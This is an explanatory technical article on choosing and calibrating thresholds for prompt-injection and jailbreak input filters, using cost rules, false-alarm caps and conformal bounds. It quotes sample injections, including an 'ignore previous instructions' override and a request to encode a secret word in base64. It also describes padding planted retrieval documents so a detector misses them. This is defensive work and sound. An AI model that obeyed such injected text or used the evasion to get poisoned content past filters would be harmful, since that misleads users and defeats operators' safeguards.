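# Setting and adapting thresholds for AI input filters, with and without labelled attacks

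## How an input filter turns text into a decision

An AI input filter is software that reads text on its way to a large language model and decides whether to pass it, block it or escalate it for a closer look. Companies put these filters in front of chatbots, document summarisers and agents (language models that call tools, such as an email search or a payment system, on a user's behalf). The text may come from the user or from a web page, email or database record that the application has fetched. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, describes the filter as an extra checkpoint with two possible results, allow and block. After a block, the user sees a stock refusal instead of the model's answer.

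Filters mostly look for two kinds of attack. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in the material a model is processing so that the model follows them instead of doing its original task. In a jailbreak, someone words a request to get around the model's safety training, usually to obtain content the model would otherwise refuse to produce.

### From text to score to action

Suppose a user asks an application to summarise a document. The filter receives both the request and the document. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses the Declaration of Independence as the document and adds a sentence at the end that tells the model to ignore its previous instruction and output the word "Injected". That output is harmless, but the added sentence is still an injection because it replaces the task.

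The detector is the part of the filter that scores each text, giving higher scores to text that looks more like an attack. The filter intervenes on any text that scores at or above a threshold. If the request scores 0.02 and the document scores 0.97, a filter with a threshold of 0.90 passes the request and blocks the document.

Escalation requires a second threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A detector that uses little compute passes everything at or below the lower threshold, flags everything at or above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model for a second check. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90, a document that scored 0.70 would go to the language model. In the paper's tests, the detector sent about 8% of inputs to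 the language model, and the two together made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. An operator can also escalate inputs to a human reviewer.

The effect of a block depends on the application. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studied filters that screen what an agent's tools return. In that setting, the application either drops a flagged output or stops and asks a person, and if the output was harmless, the user loses the task either way. In one banking task, the agent changed a password and the tool returned the confirmation "Password updated." PIGuard, a publicly available detector, scored that message 1.00, so near the top of the scale that only an extreme threshold could have let it through.

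### Kinds of detector

The oldest and most transparent detectors are keyword rules. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) includes a rule set in which each matching pattern adds a fixed weight. One sample prompt tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and to encode a secret word in base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits. It scores 3.6 for the override attempt, 2.8 for the encoding and 2.0 for the combination, a total of 8.4. Another prompt asks for the next steps in a known exploit and for help hiding the evidence. It scores only 0.9 because the rules mainly match attempts to displace instructions, and this prompt doesn't contain one.

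Small fine-tuned classifiers are the most common choice in published comparisons. Developers take a compact pre-trained language model and train it further on texts labelled benign or malicious, so that it outputs a score between 0 and 1. A typical example is Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, usually called Prompt Guard 2. According to its model card, it labels a text malicious if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, even if the content is harmless or the attack is unlikely to work. It reads at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so whoever runs it has to split a longer document into segments and score each one.

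A probe is a small classifier whose input is not the text but the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. The model produces these anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of theirs at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language-model classifier. Only someone with access to the guarded model's activations can use a probe.

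The last kind is a second language model acting as judge. Liu shows the judge the user's request and one tool output, and asks whether the output is meant to steer the assistant towards an action the user never requested. The score is the probability the judge assigns to "Yes" as its first word, relative to "No". Some judges don't produce a score. The prompted Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues tested return only a decision, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

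### Counting errors

Suppose a tester runs a filter on 1,000 texts and knows which of them are attacks.

| | Filter intervenes | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign texts | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the share it lets through, here 10%, so the two always sum to 100%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts on which the filter intervenes, here 9 of 900, or 1%. Prevalence is the share of all texts that are attacks, here 10%. The filter's operating point is the pair of FPR and detection rate that a given threshold produces, here 1% and 90%.

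These rates depend on which texts the tester counts as benign and on whether the tester counts single texts or whole tasks. Jacob and colleagues treat every text without an injection as benign, even if it is malicious in some other way, so flagging a jailbreak counts as a false alarm in their test. In Liu's tests, PIGuard at its default threshold flagged 29.5% of benign tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. Because most tasks involve several outputs and one false alarm is enough to stop a task, it would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

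### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

The share of a filter's interventions that are correct depends on how common attacks are, even if the detector and threshold stay the same. In the table, 90 of the 99 interventions are correct. If the same filter ran on a service that receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks, it would catch 90 of the attacks but also intervene on 1% of the 999,900 benign prompts, which is 9,999 of them. Fewer than one in a hundred interventions would then be correct (90 of 10,089).

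The point comes from computer security. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied Bayes' theorem to systems that watch computer logs for break-ins. Write π for prevalence, D for the detection rate and F for the FPR. The probability that an alarm is real is then

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is tiny too. Axelsson imagined a site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same FPR, cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to about 58%. He concluded that the limiting factor for such a system is its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise intrusions.

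The prompt service follows the same pattern. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%, and an FPR of 0.01% would raise it to nearly half.

Axelsson acknowledged that his prevalence figure was an assumption, and for language models the figure must vary a good deal from one service to another. He worried that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will stop responding to any alarms. When a filter blocks automatically, no officer is involved, and the 9,999 false alarms each day are instead refusals of ordinary requests.

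### The ROC curve and AUROC

An operator who finds 1% too high can raise the threshold, and will then catch fewer attacks. Jacob and colleagues measured this on the first version of Prompt Guard:

| Threshold | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.91% | 22.82% |
| 0.999 | 1.80% | 17.02% |
| 0.99988 | 1.03% | 12.81% |

Plotting the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the filter flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A detector that guessed at random would lie on the straight line between those two corners.

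The area under this curve, AUROC (also written AUC), summarizes it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text, with ties counting half. For example, three attacks might score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, and four benign texts 0.85, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The attack scores higher in ten of the twelve possible attack-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

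AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all seven scores are divided by ten, the AUROC is still 0.83, but a threshold of 0.80, which used to catch two attacks with one false alarm, now flags nothing. An operator therefore cannot use AUROC to decide where to set the threshold. Jacob and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.874 for the detector in the table above, but a reader could not derive any of the table's three rows from that number. AUROC also averages over the whole range of false-positive rates, most of which no operator would tolerate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still catch few attacks at a strict threshold. Akinrele and Gowda therefore treat how well a detector ranks attacks above benign prompts and how well it allows and blocks under a limit on false positives as separate questions.

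### Two meanings of calibration

Writers on input filters use the word "calibration" for two different operations.

Threshold calibration means choosing a threshold so that the filter meets a stated error rate. An operator might accept false alarms on at most 1% of benign texts, which is a false-alarm budget (α) of 0.01. To stay within it, the operator could collect 10,000 benign texts, score them, and set the threshold so that no more than 100 score at or above it. These texts are the calibration set, and the operator should keep them separate from the training and test data. Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds using their test data, and say in the same paper that they should have used a separate set.

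Probability calibration adjusts the scores themselves so that a score can be read as a probability. If 1,000 texts score 0.8 and 800 of them are attacks, the detector is calibrated at that score. Detectors are often poorly calibrated. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, reports near-certain injection scores for benign texts that used security vocabulary but contained no instruction to override anything. Neural networks in general tend to be overconfident, and a standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In a two-class detector, this doesn't change the order of the scores, so the ROC curve stays the same.

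Calibrating a filter's scores and setting its threshold are separate operations, and neither can replace the other. Akinrele and Gowda write that a detector's probabilities must match observed frequencies if a threshold is to produce the intended operating point. This applies only when the operator reads the threshold off the probability scale. An operator can instead set it from the observed scores of benign texts, by counting how many reach a given score, whether or not the scores are calibrated. Even perfect calibration doesn't fix the false-positive rate. With perfectly calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.99 ensures that at least 99% of the texts the filter flags are attacks, but it doesn't determine what share of benign texts the filter flags.

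The probability that a score represents also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a developer calibrates scores on a test set in which half the texts are attacks, so that texts scoring 0.9 include nine attacks for every benign text. In the service with 100 attacks per million prompts, if attacks and benign texts look the same as they did in the test set, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. The false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.9 does not change.

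### What stands in the way of a good threshold

Filtering is harder in practice because filters serve many environments, may use more than one detector, and face attacks not yet on file. An environment is a deployment with its own users, kinds of text, guarded model and consequences of errors. Jacob and colleagues contrast a filter inside a single application with one that a model provider runs in front of all its traffic. The provider's filter also has to handle ordinary chat, where injections hardly ever occur, so almost every alarm it raises there is false. A threshold that suits the application may therefore be wrong for the provider.

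Operators also tend to have more than one detector, and their results conflict. A judge model prompted to look for harmful content might flag the exploit request that scored only 0.9 under the keyword rules. Someone has to decide what the filter does in such cases, which is harder when the scores are on different scales, as with a rule total of 8.4 and a classifier score of 0.30.

The attack row of the table is the hardest to fill. Any running service produces plenty of benign text, which an operator can use to estimate the FPR. Estimating the detection rate requires labelled attacks, and operators have only those that people have already made and collected. Liu, who tested detectors on the fixed attacks in public benchmarks, calls the resulting detection rates upper bounds, because an attacker who targeted a particular detector would lower them. Intrusion detection had the same problem a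 generation ago. Axelsson notes that in a large evaluation Lincoln Laboratory ran for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems, while false-alarm rates did not rise correspondingly.

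## Choosing a threshold by costs or by a false-alarm budget

An operator can keep a detector's default threshold of 0.5, tune it on a labelled benchmark, minimise the expected cost of errors, or cap the false-positive rate. These rules differ mainly in what the operator has to know beforehand.

| Rule | What the operator must know |
|---|---|
| Keep the default of 0.5 | Nothing |
| Get the best score on a benchmark | Labelled attacks and benign texts, in the proportions the service receives |
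| Minimise expected cost | The cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, the prevalence, and calibrated probabilities |
| Cap the FPR at α | A sample of the service's benign texts |

### Defaults and presets

A threshold of 0.5 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but few operators would consider a stolen password and a refused question equal losses. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, so their classifiers implicitly pick the more probable class.

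Some developers ship a stricter preset. Gakh and Bahsi (*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, 2025) tested three open-source tools on 1,000 benign prompts and 11,000 prompts that try to make an application reveal its hidden instructions. Two of the tools, LLM Guard and Vigil, use the same small classifier from Protect AI. LLM Guard hard-codes a threshold of 0.92 and returns only 0 or 1, so its users can't adjust it. The third, Rebuff, has a scanner that uses a second language model to score prompts, with a preset threshold of 0.9.

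| Detector | Threshold | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI classifier in LLM Guard | 0.92 (fixed) | 12.7% | 99.9% |
| Protect AI classifier in Vigil | 0.98 (recommended) | 5.0% | 98.6% |
| Protect AI classifier in Vigil | 0.999 (computed) | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Rebuff's scanner with GPT-4o | 0.9 (preset) | 0.0% | 63.8% |
| Rebuff's scanner with GPT-4o | 0.752 (computed) | 2.1% | 86.8% |

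Vigil's preset threshold was lower than the optimum Gakh and Bahsi computed, and Rebuff's was higher. With the older GPT-3.5, Rebuff's scanner flagged about half of the benign prompts at both the preset and the computed threshold, so adjusting the threshold could not fix this. The comparison slightly favours the computed thresholds because Gakh and Bahsi chose and evaluated them on the same prompts.

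The Protect AI classifier did far worse on other attacks. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) ran it at a threshold of 0.5 on texts returned by an agent's tools. It flagged 13.6% of the benign texts, close to LLM Guard's 12.7%, but caught only 13 of 133 attacks. A smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 caught no attacks and raised no false alarms. Dingeto and Leeney, who work for a company that released a competing guard with the paper, blame the gap on training data that contained no injections of this kind. They tested these detectors only at 0.5. A lower threshold might have helped Prompt Guard 2, but it could only have added to the Protect AI classifier's false alarms.

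### Tuning on a labelled benchmark

Most benchmark tuning maximises F1 or a variant of it. F1 combines precision (P), the share of interventions that are correct, with the detection rate (D):

F1 = 2PD / (P + D).

The tuner computes F1 at every threshold and keeps the threshold with the highest F1. F-beta generalizes F1 with a parameter, β, that sets the weight of precision relative to detection.

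Tuning a threshold on labelled data works well when the test data resemble the tuning data. *AlignTree* (2025), a paper on a jailbreak filter, used an F-beta score to choose a threshold for each of nine guarded models. For one model, this gave a threshold of 0.59, close to the 0.60 that performed best when other values were checked. Dingeto and Leeney tuned their own guard's threshold for F1 on 260 validation texts, which gave 0.5, and fixed it before testing.

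F1's weakness is that precision, and therefore the best threshold, depends on the prevalence of attacks. In Gakh and Bahsi's data, attacks outnumber benign prompts 11 to 1, and a filter that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 0.96. They therefore switched to an F-beta score that weights precision much more heavily than detection. This made false alarms matter, but the result still depends on the share of attacks in the data. On their data, Rebuff's scanner with GPT-4o has an F1 of 0.93 at the computed threshold and 0.78 at the preset. If attacks were 1 in 1,000 prompts and the error rates stayed the same, F1 at the computed threshold would fall to 0.08, while F1 at the preset would stay at 0.78 because the measured FPR there is zero. That measurement comes from only 1,000 benign prompts, but even if the true FPR were 0.3%, F1 at the preset would be 0.28, still well above 0.08.

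A tuner can also search over several settings at once. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) put safeguards around Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Four safety instructions could each be on or off, and a classifier that read the prompt and response together could replace the response with a refusal at a threshold of 0.5, at 0.8, or never. Abdulkadir tested all 48 configurations on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 benign prompts. Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose what to try next, then ran 24 trials on 10 prompts of each kind, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on the full sets.

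Optuna found configurations about as good as the best from the full search in roughly an eighth of the time. Abdulkadir reports an order of magnitude fewer evaluations, but that counts only the trials (720 prompts against 7,200). With the retests, the total is 1,470, about a fifth of the full search.

The tuned safeguards were still weak. Jailbreaks succeeded about 90% of the time with the classifier on, compared with 96% to 100% without it. Abdulkadir used the same classifier to block responses and to judge them, and acknowledges that its blind spots affect both. The 90% rate is surprising because the filter had already replaced the responses the classifier rated worst. The classifier may have been reacting to the jailbreak prompt, which stayed in the text it judged. With 50 prompts, a measured success rate of 44% also has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the samples were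 too small to separate similar configurations.

Optuna minimised a weighted sum, with 0.4 on each of the two attack success rates and 0.1 each on delay and on the share of benign prompts that led to a response rated harmful. Abdulkadir says he picked these weights by hand. Such weights stand in for prevalence and the costs of error, which nobody has estimated.

### Minimising expected cost

The cost rule makes those quantities explicit. Let p be the probability that a text is an attack, C_FP the cost of blocking a benign text, and C_FN the cost of passing an attack. Count each as the extra loss compared with the right decision on the same text. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and passing has an expected cost of pC_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice, or at least no worse, when

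(1 − p)C_FP ≤ pC_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This is Elkan's result. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an operator doesn't need to price either error in money.

Suppose the operator of a chat assistant considers one missed attack as bad as 100 wrongly refused prompts. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the assistant should refuse even a text that is 98% likely to be harmless. For an agent that can make payments, a missed attack might be as bad as 10,000 false alarms, which lowers the threshold to 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. These ratios are only illustrations.

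A single ratio per environment is a simplification, because costs can vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit-card payments, approving a fraud costs the full amount of the transaction. He supposes that refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraud is worth $20, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%.

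The rule also requires accurate probabilities near zero. To check a detector's calibration at 0.0001, an operator would need tens of thousands of labelled texts scored near that value to expect even a few attacks among them. When a classifier ranks examples well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically instead.

### Correcting for prevalence

The p in the cost rule is the probability in the service, and a classifier trained on a different mix of texts doesn't supply it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction. If p is the classifier's output, π the share of attacks in its training data and π′ the prevalence in service, the corrected probability is

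p′ = (π′/π)p / [(π′/π)p + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π))(1 − p)].

Suppose a classifier trained on half attacks and half benign texts gives a text a score of 0.9. If 1 text in 1,000 in deployment is an attack, the numerator is 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018. The other term in the denominator is 1.998 × 0.1 = 0.1998, so p′ is 0.0018/0.2016, or about 0.009. This is just below the chat assistant's threshold of 0.0099, so the chat assistant should pass the text, but the payment agent should block it because its threshold is lower.

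An operator can also apply the correction to the threshold and leave the scores alone. For the same classifier, the thresholds on the original scale are:

| Environment | Prevalence 1 in 1,000 | Prevalence 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant (1:100) | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| Payment agent (1:10,000) | 0.091 | 0.500 |

The default threshold of 0.5 is right for the payment agent at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 only because the high cost of missing attacks happens to offset their rarity.

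The same reasoning works with measured error rates and doesn't need calibrated scores. In Gakh and Bahsi's measurements, lowering Vigil's threshold from 0.999 to 0.98 caught another 1.8% of attacks and flagged another 3.6% of benign prompts. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is an attack, that means about 2,000 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. If these rates hold in both services, the chat assistant should keep 0.999 and the payment agent should use 0.98.

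When the prevalence is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They start with the prevalence in the training set, correct every score, take the average corrected probability as the new prevalence, and repeat until the estimate settles. In a test on artificial data with a true prevalence of 10%, the method gave an estimate of 14.7%. Using this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true prevalence. However, they did not test prevalences below 10%. In a service where 0.1% of texts are attacks, the same error of 4.7 percentage points would give an estimate of 4.8%, almost fifty times the true prevalence.

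The correction also assumes that attacks and benign texts each look the same in deployment as they did in training, and that only their proportions have changed.

### When the attacker chooses the attacks

Attackers can break both parts of that assumption. If someone runs a script that sends 50,000 injections tonight, the prevalence measured last month no longer applies. Attackers can also change what an attack looks like, so that a score of 0.9 or 0.1 no longer means what it did in the calibration data.

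Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, show how much the second change can increase missed attacks. They studied filters for retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application fetches documents for a model to base its answer on. The filters are meant to catch documents that an attacker has planted with false answers. Their own detector, with its threshold set by the cost rule, missed none of the planted documents in a medical collection. After they padded those documents to normal length with shuffled words, it missed 98.6% at its deployed threshold. The AUROC was still 0.953, and at a threshold that flagged 5% of benign documents, the detector would have missed only 32.1%. It could still rank most planted documents above benign ones, but the planted documents' scores had dropped below the deployed threshold.

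Kumar and Sahaym found that the cost rule changed no decisions in 12 of 26 conditions, because the scores were clustered at the two ends of the scale. The planted documents in these benchmarks were built in ways that made them easy to spot. For instance, each one contained the target question word for word.

The standard reply to an unknown prevalence is the minimax rule, which Saerens and colleagues mention as an alternative to estimating it: use the threshold that would be optimal at the least favourable prevalence. With miss rate M and false-positive rate F, the expected cost per text is

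πMC_FN + (1 − π)FC_FP.

If the operator picks the threshold where MC_FN equals FC_FP, this cost is the same for every π, so the attacker gains nothing by sending more or fewer attacks.

To measure the loss from this, suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for benign texts and 3 for attacks. The ratio is the chat assistant's 1:100, and one false alarm counts as one unit of loss.

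| Threshold optimal for | FPR | Miss rate | Cost per 1,000 texts, 1 in 1,000 attacks | Cost per 1,000 texts, 1 in 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 23.2% | 35 | 2,329 |
| Prevalence 1 in 100 | 6.7% | 6.6% | 74 | 725 |
| Worst case (minimax) | 37% | 0.4% | 373 | 373 |

The minimax threshold protects against a surge in attacks, but on an ordinary day it refuses more than a third of harmless prompts, and its cost is over ten times that of the threshold chosen for that day. An operator who can limit the prevalence of attacks, for example by restricting how many prompts each account may send, can use the threshold in the middle row at a much lower cost.

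Minimax is even less practical when the attacker also chooses the type of attack. If the attacker can write attacks that score just like benign text, a filter that flags a share F of benign texts misses a share 1 − F of the attacks. With a miss weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, minimax sets 100(1 − F) equal to F. This gives F = 100/101, so the filter would have to block about 99% of all texts. An operator who wants a usable threshold has to assume some limit on what attackers can do.

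### Capping the false-positive rate

Under the Neyman–Pearson criterion, the operator fixes a false-alarm budget α and, among all rules with an FPR of at most α, picks the one with the highest detection rate. This requires neither a prevalence nor a cost ratio. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a statistical review, presents the criterion as the alternative to cost-based methods, which don't explicitly keep the FPR below a set level.

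An operator needs only benign texts to set a threshold that meets the budget, because the FPR doesn't depend on attacks. For a given detector, the operator picks the lowest threshold that stays within the budget, since a higher one can't catch more attacks and may catch fewer. With a budget of 2%, an operator choosing between the two Vigil thresholds would take 0.999.

Maximising detection across all possible rules is harder. A filter that blocked 1% of texts at random would meet a 1% budget and catch 1% of attacks. To do better, it has to block texts that are much more common among attacks than among benign texts. Suppose texts containing base64 and texts mentioning a system prompt each make up 1% of benign traffic, with no overlap. The filter can block only one group within the budget, and it should be the group that is more common among attacks. The operator can't identify that group from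 benign traffic alone, so the developer has to use attack data earlier, when training the detector. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) similarly states that more attack examples in training lower the miss rate but don't affect control of the FPR, and that nobody can prove, without assumptions about the distributions, that the miss rate is the lowest possible.

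A capped threshold also stays the same when the prevalence changes. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), which applies the criterion to text classification, has an example in which a threshold of 1.65 keeps the FPR at 5%. When the class to be detected is twice as common as the other, the capped threshold is still 1.65, while the threshold that minimises total errors is 0.65, with an FPR of 25.7%. An attacker who floods the service or rewrites the attacks can lower the number caught, but can't make the filter refuse more harmless prompts.

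Akinrele and Gowda argue for judging detectors at fixed low false-positive rates, but a cap on that rate doesn't show whether a filter is worth running. In the earlier example, a service received 100 attacks among 1,000,000 prompts a day, and a filter with an FPR of 1% caught 90 of them. At the chat assistant's cost ratio of 1:100, the 9,999 false alarms and 10 misses add up to a daily loss of 10,999 units, compared with 10,000 without a filter. The payment agent's operator, who counts each miss as 10,000 units, would cut the daily loss from 1,000,000 to about 110,000 with the same filter. The cost ratio therefore still matters when an operator chooses α.

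The operator also has to measure the FPR on a sample. According to *Imbalanced classification*, a threshold that flags exactly 1% of the sample has a real chance of flagging more than 1% of future benign texts, so guaranteeing an FPR of at most 1% requires a margin that depends on the sample size.

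## Setting a threshold from benign traffic alone

The simplest way to apply a false-alarm budget α is to score a sample of benign texts and set the threshold so that a share α of them reach it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) did this with a 5% budget to evaluate jailbreak detectors that use the guarded model's activations. The benign sample was 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of ordinary instructions. With its threshold set this way, one detector on Meta's Llama 2 caught 92.9% of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks and flagged close to 5% of the Dolly prompts held back for testing.

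With so few prompts, the match could easily have been worse. If an operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of 200 benign scores, the true FPR falls between about 2.4% and 8.4% in 95% of cases. *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, the vendor 0DIN's guide to its own detector, similarly warns that when the measured rate on 50 benign prompts is 3%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. 0DIN tells customers to collect at least 100 labelled attacks and 100 benign prompts, but an operator who only wants to cap the FPR doesn't need the attacks.

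Some developers use the highest benign score as the threshold. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this in one experiment and uses the 90th percentile of a set of safe samples in another. The 90th percentile sets a budget of 10%, but the budget set by the highest score depends on the sample size. On average, about 1 in 21 further safe inputs will exceed the highest of 20 scores, compared with about 1 in 2,001 for the highest of 2,000.

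### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value measures how unusual a new text's score is among the calibration scores. If the calibration set contains n benign texts and s(x) is the score of a new text x, then

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

The filter intervenes when p(x) ≤ α. Suppose 4 of 999 calibration texts score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 5/1,000, or 0.005, and a filter with α = 0.01 blocks the text. The 0.005 is not the probability that the text is benign, because the formula doesn't include how common attacks are.

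The guarantee is that P(p(x) ≤ α) ≤ α when x is benign. It requires the new text and the calibration texts to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

To prove it, add the new text x to the n calibration texts, and let k be α(n + 1) rounded down. The numerator of p(x) is the number of these n + 1 texts that score at least as high as x, including x itself. So p(x) ≤ α exactly when that number is k or less.

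At most k of the n + 1 texts can meet this condition. If k + 1 did, the lowest-scoring of them would have k + 1 texts, including itself, scoring at least as high as it does, which breaks the condition. Under exchangeability, the new text is equally likely to be any member of the group, so it meets the condition with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

The proof doesn't depend on the detector's quality or the shape of the score distribution. Tied scores can only push the FPR further below α. Without ties, the average FPR is within 1/(n + 1) of α.

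*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) applies the argument to a detector that looks for signals embedded in generated text. Its threshold is the highest of 512 calibration scores from examples without a signal, so another such example exceeds it with probability at most 1/513. A separate check for confusing one signal with another has the same bound, so the probability of either error is at most 2/513, or about 0.39%.

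### A guarantee for one calibration set

The probability in the conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. An operator draws one set and applies the resulting threshold to every prompt, so an unlucky draw affects all of them.

With n = 99 and α = 1%, the threshold is the highest of the 99 benign calibration scores, and the filter intervenes only on texts that score above it. The filter's true FPR exceeds 1% whenever none of the 99 texts comes from the highest-scoring 1% of benign traffic, which happens with probability 0.99^99, or about 37%. The average FPR across calibration draws is still 1%, because other draws give lower rates.

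More calibration texts make the overshoot smaller but not less likely. With 2,000 texts, the true FPR has about a 47% chance of exceeding 1%, but only about a 5% chance of exceeding 1.4%. With 99 texts, it has a 5% chance of exceeding 3%.

Tong, Feng and Li replace the average with a stated level of confidence in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Sort the n benign scores from lowest to highest and call the k-th one T(k). Suppose the filter intervenes on every text that scores above T(k). Its FPR can exceed α only if at least k of the calibration scores lie below the true cutoff for the top share α of benign traffic. Each score lies below that cutoff with probability 1 − α, so the chance of breaking the budget is at most

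v(k) = Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts out of n. The operator picks a tolerance δ for this chance, such as 5%, and uses the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ.

The strictest available choice is k = n, the highest benign score, for which v(n) = (1 − α)^n. If even that exceeds δ, the calibration set is too small. The minimum is therefore log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up. At 95% confidence, this comes to:

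| False-alarm budget | Minimum benign texts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

An operator with only the minimum number of benign texts gets the guarantee but misses more attacks. The next table uses the bell-curve detector from the discussion of minimax, whose scores centre on 0 for benign texts and 3 for attacks. If its operator knew the benign distribution exactly, a threshold with an FPR of 1% would catch 75% of attacks.

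| Benign texts | Number allowed above the threshold | Average true FPR | Detection rate at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 73% |

Tong and colleagues compared their rule with the plain quantile on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 points each, with about half the points benign. With a budget of 5%, only about half of the quantile thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages error rates over several splits of the data, did no better. Their rule kept the true FPR within budget at least 95% of the time.

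*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) develops p-values with the same kind of guarantee and likewise finds that they detect fewer outliers on average than ordinary conformal p-values. The ordinary version may suit an operator who recalibrates often and can tolerate a week with too many false positives if the average rate is right. An operator who sets a threshold once for millions of users has more reason to accept detecting fewer outliers in exchange for the guarantee.

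The minimum applies to the benign texts the operator holds out for choosing the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), a follow-up on sample sizes, notes that the training data have no such minimum. The held-out texts also have to be independent draws from the same distribution. Three hundred prompts that one customer's script generated from a single template are not independent, so the calculation would make the operator far too confident.

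### Fitting the tail

An operator with 10,000 benign texts cannot use the order-statistic rule at 95% confidence for a budget of 0.01%, but can use extreme value theory to extrapolate beyond the highest scores in the sample. This method, called peaks over threshold, relies on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, also called the second theorem of extreme value theory (*Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, 2024). Under mild conditions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high enough starting level u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the overall distribution of scores. The generalized Pareto distribution has a scale parameter σ and a shape parameter γ, and γ determines how slowly the tail thins out.

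Suppose N of the n calibration scores exceed u. The estimated probability that a benign text scores above some higher level z is

(N/n)(1 + γ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

Setting this equal to α and solving for z gives the threshold:

z = u + (σ/γ)[(αn/N)^(−γ) − 1].

When γ is zero, the formula becomes z = u − σ ln(αn/N).

For example, suppose 200 of 10,000 benign texts have raw detector scores above 4.0, before the detector converts them to values between 0 and 1, and the fitted scale parameter is 0.8. For a budget of 0.01%, αn/N is 0.005. The threshold is then 7.3 if γ is −0.1, 8.2 if γ is 0, and 9.6 if γ is 0.1. With 200 scores in the tail, the standard error of γ is about 0.08, so these values of γ are hard to distinguish from the data. If the operator uses 8.2 and γ is really 0.1, the true FPR is nearly three times the budget.

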